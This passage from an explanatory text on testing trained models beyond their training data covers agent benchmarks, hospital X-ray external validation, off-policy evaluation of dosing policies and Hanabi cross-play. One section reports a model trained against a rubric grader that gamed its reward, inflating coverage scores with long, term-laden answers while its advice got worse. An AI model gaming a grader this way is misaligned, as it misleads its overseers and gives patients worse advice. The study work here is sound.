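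Whole task families are a harder test. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, trained AI agents that use software tools. When all of a model's attempts at a task fail, their method (RTI) has the model repair a failed attempt with help from the grading criteria, then learn from the repaired version. For one of their five benchmarks they picked 20 tasks that the untuned model had rarely solved. They made eight variants of each for training, with new names, dates and figures but the same tools and structure, and kept the originals for testing. They later tested the same models on 179 tasks from families that had contributed nothing to training. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, in per cent:

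| Model | 20 tasks from the training families | 179 tasks from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 26.3 | 54.3 |
| GRPO | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| RTI | 85.0 | 62.9 |

RTI gained 58.8 points on the familiar families and 8.6 on the others. The untuned model had more failures to correct on the familiar families, but that explains only part of the difference, because RTI also removed a larger share of the failures there (80%, compared with 19% on the others).

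With four attempts at each of 179 tasks, sampling noise gives the difference between two models a standard error of at most 2.6 points. RTI's 8.6-point gain is well above that, while GRPO's 2.2-point gain could be noise. The 85.0% supports a claim about new instances of 20 known tasks, and the rise from 54.3% to 62.9% supports a much smaller claim about agent tasks in general. The researchers suggest that faulty or impossible tasks held down the 62.9%. They may have, but RTI had not reached a ceiling, since it solved more of the 179 tasks when given several attempts.

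### Questions that the records cannot answer

A test of robustness to altered inputs should compare inputs that differ only in the alteration. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 5,486 pairs of questions about a database of hospital records. A model answers by running database queries and code. The "Clean" question in each pair has an answer in the records. The "Noise" question changes one condition so that the records no longer support any answer, and the model must reply NULL and point to evidence of what is missing.

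The Noise score measures whether a model detects that the records don't support a question's premise. For example, one Noise question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first exceeded 6.0. The records show a dose at 09:00 and the high potassium result at 10:00, with no insulin afterwards. A model that overlooks the order of these events reports the 09:00 dose. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure tolerance of corrupted records or typing errors, because both questions in a pair use the same database.

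Both scores are necessary, because a model that always declined to answer would never fall for a false assumption but would be useless. These are the average success rates before and after training, in per cent:

| Model and training | Clean | Noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 30.6 | 19.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT then GRPO | 47.4 | 35.8 | 11.6 |
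| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 33.8 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT then GRPO | 51.8 | 39.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 12.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT | 42.4 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT then GRPO | 67.9 | 54.8 | 13.1 |

GRPO improved both the Noise and Clean scores at all three sizes, so the models did not just become more likely to decline. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, did make Qwen3-8B more likely to decline. Compared with SFT alone, it raised the Noise score by 11.1 points and lowered the Clean score by 10.3.

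But GRPO slightly widened the gap between Clean and Noise. If robustness means a smaller drop, the models became slightly less robust, even though they became much more useful. The averages also don't show how often a model handled both questions in a pair correctly. For Qwen3-14B after GRPO, it could be anywhere from 23% to 55% of pairs.

The training data contained 4,478 pairs of the same kind, so the models had practised spotting unsupported questions. Half of the test pairs came from question templates that also appeared in training, and the other half came from six templates that did not. The table's averages combine the two halves. Qiao and colleagues also report gains on five outside benchmarks of questions about health records.

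### Scoring above the trend

Effective robustness, a model's lead over the shifted score that its ordinary score predicts, can be estimated here because Qiao and colleagues also tested seven large models without training them on these tasks. A straight line fitted to those seven gives

predicted Noise score = 0.66 × Clean score − 3.1

In order of size, the three Qwen3 models were 2.8, 3.6 and 9.8 points above this line after SFT, and 7.6, 8.4 and 13.1 points above it after GRPO. By this measure GRPO made all three more robust, even though the plain difference between their scores grew.

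However, the line is only a rough guide, because the seven models themselves range from 14 points below it to 7 or 8 above. Only the largest GRPO model clearly stands out from them. That model had also been trained to reply NULL with evidence, while the seven were only given the instructions, so its lead over the trend may partly reflect familiarity with the expected reply.

Effective robustness is more informative when ordinary models follow the trend closely. Pan (2026), in *TAPE*, trained seven kinds of agent, none of them language models, from scratch on a puzzle with a row of 32 black or white cells. The agent flips one cell at a time, and a hidden rule rewrites the row after each flip. Pan repeated every training run with 20 seeds and tested the agents on rules left out of training. Success rates ranged from 6.2% to 8.2% on the training rules and from 3.6% to 5.6% on the new ones.

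A line through those seven results predicts each agent's score on new rules from its score on the training rules to within about 0.2 points, roughly the uncertainty in the scores. The two agents that generalised best to new rules had also done best on the training rules, but none of the seven methods had noticeable effective robustness.

### A grader that played no part in training

For database questions, training and testing can safely use the same rule to score answers, as long as the rule reliably recognises correct ones. Open-ended advice has no such rule, so developers often write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and have a second language model award credit for each. Training against this grader can teach a model to earn credit without giving better advice, and its higher scores on a test with the same kind of rubric will then look like an improvement.

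*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using the sum of the rubric points as the reward. They then scored the model on two sets of criteria. "Coverage" used the same kind of rubrics as training. "Appropriateness" used physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Their own method, ProRubric, rewards a group of related points only if the answer satisfies all of them.

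| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training cut the model's score on the physicians' criteria by more than half, even though it appeared to work when judged by coverage scores alone. Even with ProRubric, the model scored well below its untrained level on those criteria. When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum of points wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

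The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both columns, so the opposite results came from the criteria, not the judge. The choice of judge also matters. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half after it, a judge from the same family as the training grader passed the answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. Training had made the answers more convincing to that family of judges in particular.

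One held-out judge may not be enough either. The researchers showed two judges pairs of answers without a rubric. In medicine, the judges preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. When judges disagree this much, settling whether training helped requires human experts or questions with checkable answers.

The team also found an easy way to look for the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and checked how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on this reward would therefore strongly favour adding terms and do little to preserve the main advice.

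### Choosing a checkpoint without the test

A training run produces many checkpoints, and their scores vary partly by chance. If researchers pick the checkpoint with the best test score and report that score, it tends to be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will be 7.7 points too high on average. With two checkpoints, it will be 2.8 points too high on average.

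In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) chose a checkpoint by its results on the held-out cases, and they openly label it as chosen that way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model to question a simulated patient and then choose an action. Each question carries a small penalty, so the model has to decide when it has enough information to act. The chosen checkpoint, at step 40, was the best one from a method they call decoupled GRPO, which trains the questioning and the final decision separately. Credit-assignment GRPO, the alternative in the table, rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient, and its figures are averages over three training seeds.

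| Model | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-assignment GRPO | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Decoupled GRPO, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Decoupled GRPO, final step (60) | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

At step 40, decoupled GRPO looks clearly better for high-risk patients. By the final step that advantage is gone, and it asks more than twice as many questions as the alternative. Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so a different result for one patient could account for most of the difference. Murphy and Saenz call the step-40 result optimistic and report the final checkpoint beside it, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of checkpoint.

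A model can get worse late in training, so the final checkpoint isn't always the right one to report. Developers can choose a checkpoint using a separate validation set, then run the test once on that checkpoint. Choosing it by its test score and then retesting it with new evaluation seeds is a weaker method. This removes the luck of sampling, but the checkpoint may still suit those particular questions unusually well.

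The simulator can generate any number of patients, so this study could have had a validation set without the usual loss of training or test questions. A few hundred extra high-risk cases could have been used to choose the checkpoint, and a few hundred more to test it.

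## Testing at hospitals the model was not trained on

When a team trains and tests a model on one hospital's records, the test patients are new but the scanners, staff and record-keeping stay the same. External validation tests the finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Researchers have externally validated several GRPO-tuned models that identify findings in chest X-rays or in radiologists' reports on them, and the results conflict.

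### What changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals treat different patients. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, who studied the transfer of a sepsis warning score between continents, found septic shock in 31.3% of cases at Utrecht's university hospital and 23.3% in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston. Chest X-ray collections differ much more. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, had radiologists apply one list of findings to reports from three sources: MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray counterpart of MIMIC-III; the National Institutes of Health (NIH); and MIDRC, a medical imaging repository. These are the percentages of reports with each finding:

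| Finding | MIMIC (100 reports) | NIH (50) | MIDRC (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 33 | 76 | 98 |
| Fluid around the lung | 31 | 62 | 78 |
| Tubes, lines and other devices | 25 | 68 | 70 |
| Partial lung collapse | 27 | 12 | 0 |

These rates affect the scores directly, because studies of this kind usually report F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed findings:

F1 = 2 × findings correctly reported / (findings reported + findings present)

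Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly reports pneumonia in 10% of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 30% have pneumonia, it makes 240 correct reports and 70 false ones, and its F1 is 480/610 = 0.79. At a hospital where 5% have pneumonia, it makes 40 correct reports and 95 false ones, and its F1 is 80/185 = 0.43, even though it distinguishes patients with and without pneumonia equally well at both hospitals.

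Hospitals also use different X-ray machines, whose images vary in contrast, sharpness and printed markers, and a model can learn to recognise the hospital from these details. If one hospital's patients are sicker, recognising the hospital helps the model predict diagnoses in the training data but causes errors elsewhere. Medical practice varies too, including which patients get an X-ray and which drugs doctors prefer.

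The label convention, meaning the categories and the rules for assigning them, is easier to overlook. If a report mentions "possible pneumonia", one dataset may record the finding as uncertain while another must count it as present or absent. A model trained under one convention can then lose points under the other without misreading anything.

### An X-ray model that gained at Stanford and lost at NIH

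In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) built ChexReason from MedGemma-4B, Google's medical vision-language model. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 MIMIC images with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 more. The main part of the reward was the number of findings on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the model lists edema and pneumonia and the correct list is edema and fracture, this part is 1/3.

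The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives every category's F1 equal weight in the average, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

| Test images | Untuned | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, 500 (used for development) | 27.0 with the best of nine prompts | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| CheXpert, 518 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.6 |
| NIH, 488 | 24.3 | 29.9 | 24.3 |

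Compared with the SFT checkpoint, GRPO raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Berger and colleagues conclude that GRPO fitted the model to the CheXpert label convention and made it worse at identifying findings that hold across hospitals. They also conclude that supervised training may be the safer choice for clinical use.

SFT lowered the untuned model's score on CheXpert by 8.0 points, and GRPO recovered 6.4 of them. On NIH, SFT added 5.6 points and GRPO removed them. GRPO therefore moved the model back towards its original scores on both tests, and after both stages it scored no higher than the untuned model on either.

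CheXpert's images come from Stanford Hospital and the training images came from Boston, so CheXpert also tests the model at an unseen hospital, although the paper's results section calls it "in-distribution". It uses the same 14 categories as MIMIC, so the gain on CheXpert is evidence that GRPO can help at a new hospital when the labels stay the same.

The two tests also score different categories. NIH's labels cover only nine of CheXpert's 14, and the other five produced 90% of the CheXpert gain. Lung opacity alone, where F1 rose from 16.1 to 74.3, produced 65% of the gain. On the nine shared categories, GRPO raised the CheXpert average only from 26.4 to 27.4. Much of the contrast between the 23% gain on CheXpert and the 19% loss on NIH therefore comes from scoring different categories. That difference does not explain the NIH loss itself. Scores there fell in seven of the nine categories,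 and one category, a catch-all for minor pleural findings, accounted for a third of the total loss.

If GRPO had mainly taught the model the label convention, its score should also have risen on the MIMIC images, which follow that convention. It rose by only 0.5 points, and micro-F1, which pools all the findings and so gives common ones more weight, fell from 41.5 to 39.1. The team also used these images to pick the checkpoint, which tends to inflate the score.

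Berger and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They trained two GRPO models from the same SFT checkpoint, one with each reward formula, and do not report repeating either run with another seed. It is therefore unclear how much of the 5.6-point loss on 488 images would appear in another run.

They find support in NV-Reason, an NVIDIA model that also went through GRPO, with 50 times as much training data. It scored 75.5 on CheXpert but only 29.7 on NIH. Without a score for NV-Reason before GRPO, nobody can tell whether GRPO caused the drop. NV-Reason is also less robust than ChexReason but still scored 5.4 points higher on NIH.

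### A report reader that gained only away from home

In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to extract findings from X-ray reports. Each finding comes with a status (present, absent or uncertain) and a supporting quotation. CheXbert, an existing labelling program, produced the training labels for 22,000 MIMIC reports, and the GRPO reward was based mainly on agreement with those labels.

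People had labelled all three test sets. One contains 685 MIMIC reports with the CheXpert categories used in training. Another contains 350 MIMIC reports with a different set of categories, called MAPLEZ, and the last contains 200 NIH reports with the MAPLEZ categories. These are the changes in micro-F1 for detecting findings, in points, from the SFT model to the GRPO model:

| Model size (parameters) | 685 MIMIC reports | 350 MIMIC reports, new labels | 200 NIH reports, new labels |
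|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.3 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 billion | 0.0 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| 95% interval, 3 billion | −0.7 to +0.6 | +0.5 to +2.7 | −0.1 to +4.6 |

GRPO did not improve results on data from the training source, and improved them only slightly on the NIH data. All three NIH changes are positive, but the interval for the largest model just includes zero. On the harder measure, which also scores the status of each finding, the NIH changes were +3.6, −1.3 and +1.5. The intervals come from resampling the test reports, and each model was trained only once, so they don't capture variation between training seeds. Yu and colleagues describe GRPO as an optional refinement and call these tests exploratory.

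On the NIH reports, the largest model also scored 2.0 points higher than its teacher, CheXbert, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.7. It scored 3.9 points lower than CheXbert on reports from the same source as its training data.

Converting labels between conventions can change scores. To use the MAPLEZ labels, the team merged several specific findings into lung opacity. If a model confuses two of the merged findings, the error is no longer counted. Yu and colleagues found a sign of this on the 350 relabelled MIMIC reports, where a much larger model with no training on the task also beat CheXbert. On the NIH reports, that larger model trailed CheXbert despite the same merge, so the merge alone does not explain the trained model's lead there.

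### Separating the hospital from the labels

Sorting the tests by hospital and label convention makes the two studies easier to compare. The numbers are changes in F1 points from SFT to GRPO, and those for ChestPheNoT are from the 3-billion-parameter model.

| | Labels as in training | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | ChexReason, 500 MIMIC images: +0.5; ChestPheNoT, 685 MIMIC reports: 0.0 | ChestPheNoT, 350 MIMIC reports: +1.5 |
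| New hospital | ChexReason, 518 Stanford images: +6.4 | ChexReason, 488 NIH images: −5.6; ChestPheNoT, 200 NIH reports: +2.3 |

Each study lacks one combination of labels and hospital. ChexReason has no test with new labels at the training hospital, so its reversal between Stanford and NIH could be due to the labels, the hospital or both. ChestPheNoT has no test with familiar labels at a new hospital, but it can isolate the effect of the labels by comparing results within MIMIC, and the effect of the hospital by comparing results on the MAPLEZ labels.

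The standard errors of its three changes, calculated from the published intervals, are roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 points. Changing the labels at the same hospital raised GRPO's gain by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Changing the hospital as well raised it by a further 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. There is some evidence that changing the labels mattered for this model, though not for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and no real evidence that changing the hospital did.

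ChestPheNoT's result is not a valid substitute for ChexReason's missing one. ChexReason uses images, which carry traces of the equipment that took them. ChestPheNoT uses text in which a radiologist has already interpreted the image, so its main difficulty is unfamiliar wording. The two also differ in their models, rewards and versions of F1.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that reinforcement tuning doesn't always damage transfer to another hospital, though it may still do so for images. Because ChexReason and NV-Reason both did badly at NIH, Berger and colleagues suggest that the cause is probably reinforcement tuning of small models on standard benchmarks. But ChestPheNoT is a small model that was reinforcement-tuned on labels of the same kind, and its detection scores at NIH rose at all three sizes.

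Relabelling could fill the missing cells. If the same radiologists labelled a few hundred images each from MIMIC and NIH under both conventions, researchers could score each model in all four cells on the same categories.

### The same labels at three sites

Wei and colleagues come close to that design, because they used one list of 13 findings at all three sites. They fine-tuned three language models on 2,000 MIMIC reports that GPT-4o had labelled, then trained them with GRPO on the same reports. Like ChexReason's Stanford test, their tests on NIH and MIDRC reports used new sites but familiar labels.

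GRPO improved micro-F1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and site. The largest gains were 13.2% on MIMIC, 12.8% on NIH and 8.0% on MIDRC, each with a different model. But the test sets are tiny. On the 50 MIDRC reports, the Qwen model's final score of 66.1 has a 95% interval from 56.2 to 74.8. On a larger set of 1,000 MIMIC reports labelled by GPT-4o, GRPO raised two models by 6.7 and 5.0 points and lowered the third, Llama, by 0.5.

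The prompts may explain part of the gain. GRPO training and testing used the same prompt, which included a worked example and asked for reasoning. The SFT prompt had no example, and the SFT answers left the reasoning blank. The SFT models were therefore tested with an unfamiliar prompt, regardless of the hospital.

A stronger comparator changes the picture. The team also gave each SFT model a little more supervised training, on 200 reports with written reasoning, in place of GRPO. These are GRPO's leads over that alternative, in F1 points:

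| Model | MIMIC | NIH | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +7.7 | −1.2 | −13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | −3.3 | +9.4 |
| Phi-3 | +2.3 | +3.6 | −2.7 |

GRPO scored higher in all three comparisons at the training hospital and in two of the six elsewhere. Across those six, it averaged 1.2 points lower. With 50 reports per site, the true difference could be zero, but these results do not support the idea that GRPO transfers better than training on a small amount of well-chosen supervised data.

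### Why one new hospital is weak evidence

The table above also suggests how much a method's advantage can vary between sites. Qwen's results run from +7.7 to −13.1. Small test sets explain some of that range, but probably not all of it.

Let μ be a method's average gain across all the hospitals of interest. The true gain at any one hospital differs from μ, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of those differences. Testing on a limited number of patients adds a further error, with standard deviation s. If a study tests H randomly chosen hospitals and averages the gains, the standard error of that average is

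√((τ² + s²) / H)

Testing more patients per hospital shrinks s, but even if s reached zero, the standard error would still be τ/√H. Only testing at more hospitals can reduce it further. The same arithmetic limits a 30-question maths exam, with questions in place of hospitals.

The table gives this minimum standard error, in points:

| Spread between hospitals (τ) | 1 hospital | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
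| 1 point | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 points | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 points | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

ChestPheNoT gained 2.3 points at NIH, where s is about 1.2. If τ is 3, the standard error of this gain as an estimate of the average gain across hospitals is √(9 + 1.44) = 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −4.0 to 8.6. Even with a million NIH reports, the interval would run from −3.6 to 8.2. The published interval of −0.1 to 4.6 is correct for the narrower question of whether GRPO helped on NIH reports like these.

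A single hospital also gives no information about τ, so the 3 points assumed for it had to be a guess. Testing at two hospitals adds little. If the gains were 2 and 4 points, the mean would be 3 points with an estimated standard error of 1, but a 95% interval based on two values extends 12.7 standard errors either way. To measure the average gain to within 2 points, a study would need about 12 hospitals if τ is 3 and about 27 if τ is 5.

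These figures assume that the hospitals are a random sample of the places where people will use the model, but public datasets come disproportionately from large research hospitals. Combining papers doesn't help much, since the three X-ray studies all trained on MIMIC and tested on NIH. Someone who plans to use a model at just one hospital only needs a large enough test there, because τ no longer matters.

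### Leaving out one hospital at a time

In leave-one-hospital-out testing, a team with data from, say, five hospitals trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every hospital has been left out once. The team does the same for the comparator and calculates the difference between the two scores at each hospital.

Suppose GRPO's gains over SFT at the five hospitals are +4, +1, −3, +5 and +3 points. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so the standard error is 3.2/√5 = 1.4. With five values, the 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way, from −1.9 to 5.9. GRPO looks promising, but the data don't establish an average gain, and the third hospital would have been better off with SFT. Testing only at the fourth hospital would have shown a 5-point gain and missed both the variation between hospitals and the loss at the third.

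The left-out hospital must not influence development decisions either. Any two of the five training sets share three of their four hospitals, so the gains are partly dependent on each other and the interval is somewhat too narrow. One comparison takes ten training runs, and more if each is repeated with several seeds. All five hospitals also need the same label convention, or the measured spread will mix differences between hospitals with differences in labelling.

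### Judging advice that nobody followed

For a model that reads X-rays, a test at a new hospital needs only images and correct labels. A treatment policy, which recommends a drug dose as a patient's condition changes, is much harder to test. The records show what happened under the doses that clinicians chose, but not what would have happened under the policy's.

Researchers usually train these policies by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records without treating anyone. They then estimate the results by off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy (the clinicians') to judge another. One common method, importance weighting, gives most weight to patients whose recorded treatment happens to match the new policy's advice. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the stay:

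w = product of (policy's probability of the recorded dose / clinicians' probability of the recorded dose)

The estimated result of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) applied this to a sedative used in intensive care. Their policy recommends one of about 15 doses every six hours. For the weighting, they gave the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 among the others, or about 0.0007 each.

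Suppose clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing each recorded dose. A patient whose four doses in a day all match the policy's advice gets a weight of (0.99/0.5)⁴ = 15.4. If one of the four differs, the weight falls to about 0.011, nearly 1,400 times smaller. Complete matches are rare in long stays. A policy that agrees with clinicians on 80% of decisions, independently each time, matches every decision in 21% of seven-decision stays and 2% of 17-decision stays.

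A few patients can therefore determine the whole estimate. The effective sample size measures how many patients really contribute:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size is 100 if 100 patients have equal weights, but about 1.15 if one patient has a weight of 15.4 and the other 99 have a weight of 0.011 each. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each outcome has variance σ² and the weights are fixed, that variance is σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)², which is σ² divided by the effective sample size, so the estimate is as noisy as an unweighted average over that many patients.

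### Three effective patients in Seoul, eight in Salzburg

Lee and colleagues trained the policy on 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul and validated it on 274 in Salzburg. The effective sample size was 3.33 in Seoul and 8.00 in Salzburg. It was a larger share of admissions in Salzburg, perhaps partly because records there were shorter, averaging seven decisions per admission compared with 17 in Seoul.

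The team also used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the eventual outcome of any dose for any patient, then applies it to the doses that the policy recommends. An admission counts as +1 if it ends without delirium and −1 if delirium occurs, with later outcomes discounted slightly. These are the estimated averages, with 95% intervals:

| Cohort and method | Clinicians | Policy |
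|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) |
| Seoul, importance weighting | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.31) | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) |
| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.44 (−0.47 to −0.40) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |
| Salzburg, importance weighting | −0.25 (−0.36 to −0.14) | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) |

In Seoul, the policy scores higher than the clinicians under one method and lower under the other. In Salzburg, it scores higher under both, and Lee and colleagues count this external result among the study's strengths. But no admission can score above 1, so an interval that reaches 2.67 includes impossible values. The researchers themselves say the effective samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty. At the Seoul rate, an effective sample of 100 would require about 76,000 admissions.

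Fitted Q-evaluation gives narrow intervals, but its estimates for the clinicians can be checked against their actual results in the records. In Seoul, 1,721 admissions ended without delirium and 810 with it, an average return of 0.36 before discounting. Importance weighting gives a close estimate of 0.28 for the clinicians, while fitted Q-evaluation gives −0.05. Across five subsets of the Seoul admissions, its estimates for the clinicians ranged from −0.57 to 0.44, each with an interval of about ±0.06. These intervals evidently leave out most of the prediction model's error, so the method's precise-looking estimate for the policy deserves little trust.

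Inconsistent labelling is a problem here too. In Seoul, a patient counted as having delirium after a positive bedside test, a psychiatrist's diagnosis, treatment with antipsychotics or a doctor's suspicion in the notes. Of these, the Salzburg database had only the medication records, and the team added clonidine to the list of qualifying drugs because European hospitals often use it for delirium. Under these definitions, 32% of the Seoul admissions and 61% of the Salzburg admissions involved delirium, but it is unknown how much of that difference reflects a real difference in how common delirium was. Three of the policy's 35 inputs were also missing in Salzburg.

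Both evaluation methods also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls this "rarely true", since clinicians also act on impressions they never write down. Testing at more hospitals doesn't fix this if clinicians everywhere act on the same unrecorded signs.

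### Sepsis policies with good scores and bad advice

Researchers have built many such policies for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compares two models trained on MIMIC-III. The model that imitated clinicians more closely also scored higher on fitted Q-evaluation, 65.3 against 63.4.

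They then raised the recorded level of lactate, a sign of worsening shock, and left everything else in each patient's record unchanged. Guidelines recommend more treatment as lactate rises. The model with the better scores reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, while the other increased it by about 10%. Ren and Liao's explanation is that many patients with very high lactate were dying, and clinicians had withdrawn treatment to keep them comfortable. The records don't mark those decisions, so a model that imitates the records learns to treat the sickest patients less.

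Ren and Liao describe a further test on MIMIC-IV as external validation. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so the model was tested on other records from the hospital it was trained on. The test gives little evidence of how the model would perform at hospitals with different habits of withdrawing treatment.

A policy can also fail when it moves between departments, even within a single hospital that uses the same label convention. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy developed for intensive care, could work in the emergency department, where many crucial early decisions are made. Measurements that the policy needs were often missing there. Intensive-care patients have frequent blood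 tests and constant monitoring, while someone who has just arrived in the emergency department may have had only one set of readings. If software fills the gaps with typical or repeated values, the patient's condition appears hardly to change, and the policy has little basis for adjusting the treatment.

### Records cut into equal blocks of time

Clinicians make decisions at irregular times, but most offline methods need regular steps, so researchers divide each stay into equal blocks. The blocks are conventionally four hours long for sepsis. Lee and colleagues used six-hour blocks and took the median when a block contained several measurements. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 10:00, a nurse raises the dose at 10:15, and the pressure has recovered by 11:00. A block from 8:00 to 12:00 has only one value for blood pressure and one for dose, so it may not show the drop that prompted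 the nurse to raise the dose.

*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examines the consequences in two simulators, where researchers can test a policy directly. One is a simple navigation game and the other simulates insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, both modified so that the time between decisions varies. In the resulting simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, policies trained on evenly spaced data adapted poorly to unpredictable timing. Standard retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness when the evaluation data had gone through the same processing.

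External validation can miss it for the same reason. A team that sorts a second hospital's records into the same blocks, as Lee and colleagues did with Salzburg's, tests the policy on new patients but keeps the artificial schedule.

Shorter blocks may reduce the problem. Sun compared several block lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. In one of two training setups, one- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall. But shorter blocks also mean more decisions per stay, and so more chances for the clinicians and the policy to disagree. Going from four-hour to one-hour blocks turns six decisions a day into 24. With 80% agreement on each decision, the share of patients whose treatment matches the policy for a whole day falls from 26% to 0.5%, and the effective sample size would shrink with it.

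## Agents paired with partners they did not train with

When an agent joins a new team, its partners' habits may clash with its own. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team builds five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and loses the game after three misplayed cards.

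Agents usually learn such games by self-play, training with copies of themselves. Suppose one pair happens to start treating a red hint as "play your first card". The hint only identifies which cards are red, but the habit earns points, so training strengthens it. Another pair may learn to treat the same hint as "discard your first card". Each pair does well on its own, but a mixed pair will throw away cards it needed. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found a real case in which one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

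### Reading a cross-play matrix

To detect such conventions, Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, which they called cross-play. The results form a matrix with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. Here is an invented example with three runs of the same method, where the row gives the agent that moves first:

| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
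|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 24 | 3 | 20 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| Run 3 | 21 | 3 | 25 |

The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, (24 + 23 + 25)/3 = 24. The cross-play score is the mean of the other six cells, 53/6 = 8.8. The agents from runs 1 and 3 evidently learned compatible conventions, while those from run 2 learned a different one. Without run 2, the cross-play score would be 20.5, so a team that trained only runs 1 and 3 would have reported a small gap.

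The six cross-play cells come from only three training runs, and one unusual run affects four of those cells. Playing more games therefore cannot make up for too few training runs.

### The lever that self-play never chooses

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from different runs have probably settled on different levers. If each run picks among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Strangers would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

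Their training method, other-play, makes self-play find that answer. It shuffles the labels that make no difference to the game, separately for each agent, and maximises

average over shuffles φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

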